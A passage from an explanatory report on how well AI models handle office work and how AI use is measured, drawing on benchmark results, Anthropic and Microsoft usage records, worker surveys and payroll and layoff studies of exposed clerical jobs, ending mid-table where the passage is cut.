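The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 9 mean success nine times out of ten. The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The table compares two models with the same 27-hour horizon. One has a slope of 1, which illustrates a steep fall, and the other has a slope of 0.12, roughly what the MIT FutureTech study found for written office tasks.

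| Time a person needs | Success with a slope of 1 | Success with a slope of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 60% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 57% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 81 hours | 25% | 47% |

A long horizon is very useful to an office if the model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, because it implies near-perfect work on everything that takes an hour or less. If the success rate falls gradually, the same horizon means little, because the model fails on two in five one-hour tasks and a firm couldn't use it unsupervised on any of them.

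When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken a professional, each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. So there is no project length below which the AI becomes dependable, and the Center decided that time horizons don't suit its data.

Longer software tasks mostly contain more steps of similar kinds, so they give the AI more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. The freelance projects differ in kind as well as length. The Center for AI Safety points out that a skilled professional can quickly transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which current models still can't do, while models finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. When a test mixes such projects, the hours each takes a person partly measure how slowly people draw or type, which doesn't limit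 a machine.

Success may still fall with length within a single kind of project. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across all kinds and lengths, too few to detect a gradual decline. A decline as steep as the one in the table's middle column would probably have been visible.

In the accounts office, the length of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Typing a year of old receipts into the ledger would take a clerk weeks and might suit AI well. Working out why a regular supplier suddenly sent an invoice with a new bank account might take her five minutes, because she knows who to call. METR's time horizons are more useful for office work that, like programming, has many steps and a result that a computer can check, such as building a large spreadsheet from the ledger.

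### Theorems and ordinary assignments

The models that fall short on these assignments are superhuman, or close to it, in some other fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other (the best earlier result was 240). But it completed 20.8% of the freelance projects, and at Epoch it mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but it failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee in the same month.

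One reason for the contrast is that mathematicians need only one success. If a model finds a proof in one of a thousand attempts, it has proved the theorem, as long as a computer can identify the correct attempt. A clerk has to get nearly every invoice right, and a computer can't use the ledger to pick the correct version from a thousand attempts at each one.

A mathematical problem also comes with its requirements written down, but most of the requirements for Epoch's chart were implicit, and a person has to infer them from the examples. An AI can miss them even if it is far better than the designer at mathematics.

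AI ability also varies between fields that look closely related. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but its software engineering score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues found a similar pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came top of their test but was weak at software engineering.

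Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes this as "jagged" ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. His definition of general AI leaves out dealing with other people, which he says excludes most actual jobs. It also doesn't require the AI to learn on the job, so it is easier to meet than the one used here.

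Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched, designed and built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, which he thinks would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull, the second was childish, and its explanations of the poems were confident readings that ignored what Auden had written about them. The AI hadn't noticed any of these faults, though it fixed each one within minutes once he pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the AI's taste or his own instructions.

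Much office work would go well if AI did months of work and a person sent it back three times. This is a strong case of augmentation, not automation. The person has to know what the result should be like well enough to notice what is wrong.

So acceptable office work neither requires superhuman ability in mathematics nor follows from it. The chart that Epoch handed over to AI needed only the skill of an ordinary analyst. Franzen reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most knowledge work, although Fable is the stronger model in most of its tests. Opus costs half as much per word processed and scored slightly higher in AA-Briefcase, one head-to-head test of knowledge work.

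Broad progress in AI has helped with whole assignments, though. General-purpose agents raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%, without separate systems for different kinds of work such as engagement rings and floor plans. A general-purpose model may learn to do a firm's unusual assignments before anyone builds a specialized tool for them.

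## Records of AI use and surveys of workers

Tests show what AI can do when a researcher gives it a task. To find out how much people use AI for such work, researchers have studied AI companies' records and surveyed workers. The two methods give very different results for some office jobs, including data entry.

### From conversations to a score

Observed exposure is exposure estimated from records of what people use AI for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built the best-known version in Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026). Their data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that match samples of anonymised Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. Some records come from the chat app and others from the programming interface, which firms' own software uses to send requests to Claude.

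A task counts only if at least 100 work-related records match it and the 2023 benchmark by Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, either directly or with extra software. According to Mouchel and colleagues, 100 records is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of about four million. Automated use then gets full weight and assisted use half:

task score = automated share of use + ½ × assisted share of use

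occupation score = sum, over all its tasks, of (time share × task score)

The time shares are Claude's estimates. The table applies the formula to the accounts office, with invented usage figures.

| Task | Time share | Work-related records | Automated share | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and coding invoices | 0.30 | 5,000 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Reconciling accounts | 0.20 | 90 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
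| Drafting reports | 0.15 | 40,000 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Routine correspondence | 0.15 | 60,000 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Exceptions and disputes | 0.15 | 3,000 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Handling paper | 0.05 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.48 |

Disputes score zero despite having 3,000 records, because the benchmark rated them unexposed. Reconciliations are ten records short of the 100 they need. With ten more, they would score 0.80 and the office's total would rise to 0.64. That is higher than the office's theoretical score of 0.55, because observed exposure can give a tool-dependent task a full point instead of half. Records beyond 100 don't raise a task's score, so a task that people rarely bring to Claude can score as high as one they bring to it constantly.

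### Coverage of office work

In Mouchel and colleagues' comparison, the 7.6% of tasks with any recorded Claude use had an average observed score of about 0.88. Under the formula, this means that roughly three quarters of the Claude use for a typical task in this group was automated.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, largely because firms send the job's main tasks through the programming interface. Data entry keyers, at 67%, are also in the top ten. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

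Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 90% for office and administrative work as a whole and 94% for computing. Actual coverage is much lower, reaching only 33% even in computing, where people use Claude most.

The 90% figure probably counts tasks that need additional software as fully exposed. If those tasks counted as half exposed, reaching 90% would require at least 80% of office time to be directly exposed, and GPT-4 rated only about 14% of all tasks that way. Much of the gap may therefore exist because firms haven't installed the necessary software, rather than because they aren't using abilities they already have. Massenkoff and McCrory also mention legal limits, human checking and the models' weaknesses. Their example is authorising drug refills, which the benchmark rated as fully exposed but which they never saw Claude do.

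### Automated and assisted use

Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, or only asks for adjustments to the result. It calls a conversation augmented if the user is learning something, working through versions with Claude or getting comments on their own work. The label describes only the conversation, not what happens to the job. If a clerk asks for a draft report, the conversation counts as automated even if she then rewrites half of the draft in her word processor.

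In chat, the split has moved back and forth, as Anthropic's summary of its January 2026 report shows.

| Chat conversations | Automated | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, encouraged people to work with Claude on a task instead of handing it over. If so, the split between these two kinds of use depends on product design as well as on what the models can do.

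The Index's June 2026 edition gives stronger evidence of this. When people wanted a blog post or an article, the typical conversation in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out long jobs on its own, the typical session had a single instruction. Anthropic found that people also left more decisions to the AI in Claude Code than in the other products when the model was the same. An office could therefore move from assisted to automated work by changing software, without waiting for a better model.

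Most use through the programming interface is recorded as automated, partly because firms choose tasks for it that they want to automate, and partly because the records cover only single exchanges and so miss any back-and-forth between a person and the model. In November 2025, almost half of this traffic was for computing tasks. Office and administrative support accounted for 13%, up three percentage points from August, and Appel and colleagues think this means that businesses are automating email, document processing, customer records and scheduling.

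This 13% share of Claude's requests is the most direct evidence in the Index that firms are automating routine office work. But it covers only one company's traffic and could be a tiny part of the world's office work.

### Weighting by success

Observed exposure doesn't account for whether Claude did the task well. Appel and colleagues therefore calculated "effective coverage" by multiplying each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on it and adding up the results. Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether it had succeeded.

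Data entry keyers score among the highest on this measure, although Claude use appears for only two of their nine tasks and a count of tasks would make the job look fairly safe. One of the two is reading source documents and entering the data, which takes up most of their time and which Claude usually does well. Medical transcriptionists also score higher than they would on a count of tasks, for the same reason. Microbiologists score lower, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

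By the simpler count, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in the first report. The newer figure pools every report so far and can only rise as more are added, so it is a poor measure of how fast use is growing.

Anthropic's economists had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. After they adjusted for how often AI succeeded, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using the chat data and 1.0 using the interface data.

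Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. Through the programming interface, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly with task length, probably because users break up long tasks and correct mistakes. People tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to handle, so these rates would be lower for a random selection of office work. The data are from November 2025, and several generations of better models have come out since.

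Appel and colleagues used the records to estimate that the tasks Claude covers require 14.4 years of schooling on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks, so removing them would leave most jobs less skilled. Property managers are an exception, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Autor and Thompson's argument implies that this change should raise their pay.

### Asking Claude's users

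For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to a sample of each person's sessions. It asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Respondents' answers were generally above the observed exposure of their occupations and below the theoretical exposure. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work by then.

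The respondents already used Claude often, since the researchers dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of them worked in computing, which employs 4% of Americans, and another 23% were managers. Only 12% were women, although women hold most clerical jobs in the United States. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what clerks think.

People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, they tended to mention judgement, knowledge of the situation, and relationships with other people. This result may still carry over to an accounts office, where the senior clerks who handle the disputes would probably say the same. However, experienced workers also have more reason to believe that experience matters, which may bias their answers.

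Anthropic last updated the Index's data page on June 26, 2026. Anthropic's newest research on work, *Working with AI* (2026), is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Observed exposure, like the older scores, cannot measure this kind of change.

### Microsoft's Copilot conversations

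*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, used 200,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's public chatbot. The researchers classified each conversation both by what the user was trying to do and by what the AI did. For example, if a clerk asks how to record a supplier's refund, her goal is bookkeeping, but the AI's activity is explaining. If she uploads the refund notice and asks for the ledger entry, the AI's activity is bookkeeping too.

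People most often wanted help with writing and gathering information. The AI most often provided information, wrote, taught or advised. Tomlinson and colleagues combined these activities with measures of how successful the AI was and how much of each activity it could affect, then linked them to the occupations that involve the same activities.

Observed exposure instead separates automated from assisted use and gives automated use more weight. The Microsoft measure also does not use the 2023 feasibility ratings, so it can capture uses that the raters did not foresee. But it matches conversations to 332 general activities rather than to the tasks of particular occupations. "Gathering information" covers both a clerk looking up a supplier's address and a lawyer looking for a precedent, so the measure counts the same conversations toward both occupations.

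### A national survey

Records cover only the people who use a particular product, so to find out how many workers use AI at all, researchers also have to ask people who don't use it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities. Each respondent named their occupation and saw its ten most important work activities in O*NET. They ticked the activities they did, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

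The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% by May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

Bick and colleagues describe this use as widespread but shallow.

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations that reach it | Tasks that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | Over 80% | Over 40% |
| More than 50% | About 40% | Under 3% |
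| More than 70% | About 16% | None |

In most occupations, and for nearly all tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI. An occupation can have high adoption even if no single task does, because its workers use AI for different tasks.

Savings are much smaller than exposure scores suggest when workers use AI for only a small share of the exposed work. For example, the accounts office would save 48 hours a week instead of 160 if people used AI for only 30% of that work.

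Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for little of this increase. Bick and colleagues think that people learn to use AI on one task and then carry it over to others. Those who had used it for at least six months applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, but this could be because enthusiasts both start earlier and use AI more widely. The researchers also found that workers used AI more on a given task when their other tasks were ones for which most people find it useful, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm.

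If learning is the reason, use will deepen even without better models. Firms are also at an early stage. TechInformed reports that, in a Census Bureau working paper, nearly 65% of firms that used generative AI for work tasks limited it to one to three types of task.

### Clerks use AI less than their scores predict

Bick and colleagues compared the 2023 exposure scores with how many workers in each occupation use AI. Scores that count only direct exposure explain less than 5% of the differences between occupations in AI use. Counting tool-dependent tasks at half weight raises this to 40%, and counting them at full weight raises it to 50%.

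Clerical jobs are the main exception. Six of the ten occupations that fell furthest below the prediction involve clerical or customer service work.

| Occupation | Workers who use AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
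| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |

These are the largest gaps, so they exaggerate the pattern, and they do not include bookkeeping clerks. Some figures may also rest on few people, since Bick and colleagues included any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A small sample may be why 60.7% of construction equipment operators appear to use AI.

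Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills and less reason to experiment, and that their employers may restrict AI because of confidential records and fixed procedures. For example, a clerk who finishes the invoices early gets more invoices, while a manager who drafts a plan in half the time can go home earlier or take on more interesting work. Checking documents for accuracy or compliance, which is a good part of bookkeeping clerks' work, had one of the largest shortfalls among tasks, with 7.9% of workers using AI for it against a predicted 27.6%.

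The survey may also undercount AI in these jobs. Respondents can report only the AI they know about, and a clerk may not know that a language model suggests the codes in her ledger software. The survey also asks people about tasks they still do, so it would miss invoice coding if software took it over completely. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Why records and surveys disagree

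Bick and colleagues also used their survey to estimate how AI use is spread across 332 work activities, and measured how closely the result correlated with records from three chatbots.

| Records | Correlation with the survey | Largest activity in the records |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.11 | Editing written materials, 15.1% |
| Claude | 0.34 | Designing computer systems, 16.7% |
| Copilot | 0.10 | Gathering information, 23.2% |

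In the survey, the largest activity was directing an organisation's operations, at 4.1%. The records also differ from one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. Timing probably explains some of the difference, because the data sets cover different dates and the Claude data are from early 2025.

Much of the rest comes from classifying conversations without knowing the user's job. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as an activity, yet editing accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use. In most jobs, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. If a clerk asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph of the monthly report, the classifier labels the conversation as editing and attributes it to editors. Grouping the activities into 37 broader ones raises the correlation with the survey to 0.54 for both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 for Copilot,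 so misclassification between similar activities is only part of the problem.

Shares of conversations also mix several quantities together:

number of conversations = how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × conversations per use

If clerks used AI equally often for letters and reconciliations, but each reconciliation took five conversations and each letter took one, reconciliations would appear five times as common in the records. Observed exposure partly avoids this problem because any number of records above 100 counts the same. However, misclassified records can still push the clerk's real task below that threshold and someone else's above it.

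The threshold is also harder to reach for a rare occupation than for a common one. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task may fall below it, and so score zero, for example because people don't use AI for the task, are slow to start, or use another product, as lawyers do with specialised legal services. The chat records in the January 2026 report cover only free and individual paid accounts, so they would not include an accounting department's use of company accounts.

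Researchers can link usage records to jobs if they know who is using the product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matched organisations' ChatGPT records with employees' job titles, six months after each organisation had adopted ChatGPT. Many groups of workers used it, but the intensity of use varied a good deal. This supports the survey's finding that use is wide but uneven, although only for organisations that had already bought the product.

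Observed exposure counts a task only if the 2023 ratings called it feasible. This rule excludes little traffic, because only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks that the benchmark rated unexposed. It matters more when observed exposure is used to check the ratings. A task that the raters thought impossible can never count as observed, however many people do it with Claude, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that the raters were right.

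Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%, but only 26.7% of them say they use AI at work. Both figures can be right because observed exposure includes anyone's use of Claude for the tasks that fill a keyer's day, while the survey counts only keyers who use AI themselves. A firm may use software that reads forms without a keyer, or a manager may ask a chatbot to turn a scanned table into a spreadsheet. Managers took over typing from typists in the same way, and a survey of how many typists used word processors would not have shown it.

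## Employment and hiring in exposed office jobs

A survey of clerks can miss tasks that managers or software have taken over from them. These shifts should eventually appear in payrolls, because a firm that needs less clerical work will employ fewer clerks. Economists have therefore looked for AI's effects in payrolls, hiring records and unemployment claims, usually by comparing occupations that have high exposure scores with the rest.

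### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure score and follows employment in each after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The 16% estimate compares occupations within the same firm, so a company that cut all its staff equally would not affect it.

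In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Exposed jobs for young workers are therefore 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The same measure was 15% a year earlier, so the gap has widened. The 16% comes from a different calculation, so the 19% is not an update of it. The within-firm estimates also changed more than the simple ones when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations.

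A 19% shortfall is large for the people it affects, but it comes to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss.

Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. If one clerk leaves the invented accounts office every six months and the firm never hires a replacement, the office shrinks from ten clerks to three in three and a half years without a layoff, and the people who lose out are those the firm would have hired.

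The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Young workers' employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work with Claude on tasks. Base pay changed little in either group, though the records leave out bonuses and overtime.

Dropping computer occupations, including software developers, hardly changed the results. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, office clerk and bookkeeping clerk, young workers also did worse in the more exposed ones. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects professionals.

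### Over-hiring, interest rates and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, holding some of these differences constant.

| Held constant | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
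| Scope for working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Controlling for education may correct the estimate or hide part of the effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the −9 is closer to the truth. But if AI is best at what people learn from books, a high share of graduates is partly a sign of exposure, and controlling for it removes some of the effect.

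Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below that level. The boom had already reversed by the time ChatGPT appeared.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a more sceptical conclusion from unemployment insurance records. They estimated the monthly chance that a worker in each of 22 occupational groups claims benefits. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed work than in work with little exposure, but the gap began shrinking in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. Risk in exposed groups, including office and administrative support,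 began rising months before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and this shortfall also began before ChatGPT. The researchers point to other changes in 2022, when interest rates rose steeply, technology firms reversed their pandemic hiring, and a tax rule made companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years. When their model let interest rates affect exposed occupations more than others, the period after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more.

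The payroll researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), replied to the argument about interest rates in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They showed that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. On timing, they conceded that the decline within firms becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so factors other than AI probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Frank and colleagues answer that the payroll gap widened gradually instead of opening at ChatGPT's launch, and that it shrinks once education is held constant. Both findings would fit a weak market for graduates in general.

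The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Unemployment insurance claims don't capture young people who were never hired, because people have to lose a job before they can claim. The 22 groups are also broad, and the office group combines bookkeepers with postal carriers. Frank and colleagues give good reason not to blame AI for the downturn of 2022 and 2023. Their argument is weaker for later years, because the payroll gap kept widening after interest rates began to fall.

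Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. That suggests a general slowdown, which doesn't explain why exposed jobs did worse than others.

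### Hiring in national data

Large firms are over-represented among ADP's clients, and the main analysis follows only firms that stayed in the data throughout. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but very different results for education, health and public administration. Some young people may therefore have found exposed jobs at employers outside the payroll sample.

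Government payroll data support the direction of the result. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts workers by industry and state instead of by occupation. In the most exposed fifth of industry-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates.

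She found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Automation alone can't easily explain this timing, because few firms could have rebuilt a process around a chatbot within weeks. Employers might have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this. In it, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

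Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used another government survey to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, the measure based on Claude use, with the 30% who have none. Unemployment changed similarly in both groups after ChatGPT's release. The method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a collapse in office employment but not an effect as small as the payroll records imply.

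They also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Each month, about 2% start a job in an unexposed occupation, a rate that has stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to studying, so a fall in hiring need not raise unemployment.

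### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Comparisons of exposed occupations can't show whether the firms that cut back were the ones using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an update of a 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in Denmark. They linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and jobs. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support specialists and accountants.

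After ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of workers who used chatbots barely changed relative to those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

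Where employers encouraged chatbot use, bought a company version and provided training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Across all workplaces, 85% of users said they spent the time saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active chatbot programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often moving into clerical or IT support work.

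This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in young workers' employment up to 2024. But about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to support their use, which reduces the difference between the two groups. Both groups would also shrink together if AI lowered demand for clerks everywhere, for instance because clients began keeping their own books. And a chatbot licence is weak evidence that work has been automated. The accounts office could give every clerk a chatbot and still need all ten until somebody connects an AI to the ledger.

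### Clerks and customer service representatives

Office and administrative support employs 11.4% of American workers, the largest share of any major group in *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The United States lost 130,180 customer service jobs, or 4.8%, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to official figures in the Daily Herald. BLS expects customer service jobs to fall by about that much over the whole decade to 2035. The number of general secretaries fell by 31,030, or 1.8%, between May 2024 and May 2025.

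Other exposed jobs grew overall. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed, with about 10 million jobs in all, shrank by 0.2% that year, or about 20,000 jobs, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Since customer service alone lost 130,000 jobs, the other 17 occupations must have gained roughly 110,000 combined. Medical secretaries were among the fastest growing.

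A fall in clerical employment is also weak evidence about AI because clerical jobs were already declining long before current AI. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* uses official projections for 2023 to 2033 to predict that data entry, payroll and customer service jobs will "keep shrinking". Some of the lost American jobs may also have moved abroad, including to the Philippines. Rogelberg (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that call-centre employment has kept growing, particularly overseas, and cites figures from the Philippine outsourcing industry.

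Findings about employment in exposed jobs also depend on the exposure score. In the Chicago Fed working paper *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) tracked American occupations from 2019 to 2024 using two scores. Occupations that ranked high on a measure based on Microsoft Copilot conversations gained jobs overall. Those with high or medium risk on Frey and Osborne's 2013 measure did worse than low-risk ones. The older measure gives more weight to routine work, which had been declining for decades. The result for young workers depends less on the score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, and employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% each time.

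### A company that cut its support staff

Salesforce, a business software company that also sells AI agents, is one of the clearest cases of a firm replacing routine office workers with AI. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads", as Rogelberg reports. The figure does not show how many enquiries AI now settles alone, or how many the remaining staff handle faster with its help.

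The second route could account for many job cuts. In the studies that Frank and colleagues summarise, AI raises output by 15% to 30% in real workplaces, with the largest gains for inexperienced workers. If AI helps each person on a support team handle 15% more enquiries but settles none on its own, the firm needs 13% fewer people for the same number of enquiries. With a 30% gain, it needs 23% fewer.

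Some firms later reverse such cuts. CMSWire, a trade publication, cites studies by the research firms Gartner and Forrester suggesting that companies that focus only on reducing headcount often rehire for similar work within a few years. These companies tend to overestimate what the AI can do and underestimate how complicated customers' problems are.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Customer service representatives alone lost nearly two thirds as many jobs as that total in a single year, counting losses from all causes.

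Goldman's count includes only announced layoffs for which the company cited AI, so it misses hiring freezes and unfilled posts, which account for most of the decline found in the payroll studies. Goldman separately estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month, about twice the monthly average in its layoff count.

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a similar count every month. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, up from 43,994 in October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The AI figures for November and the year come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same count.

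| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI depend on when a few large employers make announcements and what reason they give, so the sixteenfold rise from October to November doesn't mean AI improved that much at office work. November's cuts came largely from outside the technology industry. Some announcements are only plans, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product supply staff by 2030 through automation.

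Companies have reasons to blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause, a practice critics call "AI washing". Investors may prefer a story about automation to one about weak sales or past over-hiring. Firms may also cut posts to pay for AI equipment, in which case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast suggest a sensible test, which is whether a company's plan names the work that AI changes. An outsider can check a specific claim, such as that a firm's AI now codes invoices.

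In August, Goldman's analysts called AI's effects on employment "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. By late October, a Goldman memo reported effects beyond technology, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. People who lose such jobs may take longer to recover. Goldman found that their job search lasts about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over fare worst, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The hiring slowdown, however, hurts younger workers more.

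### Old data and new models

Most of the employment evidence is older than the AI that now does best on office tests.

| Evidence | Latest data |
|---|---|
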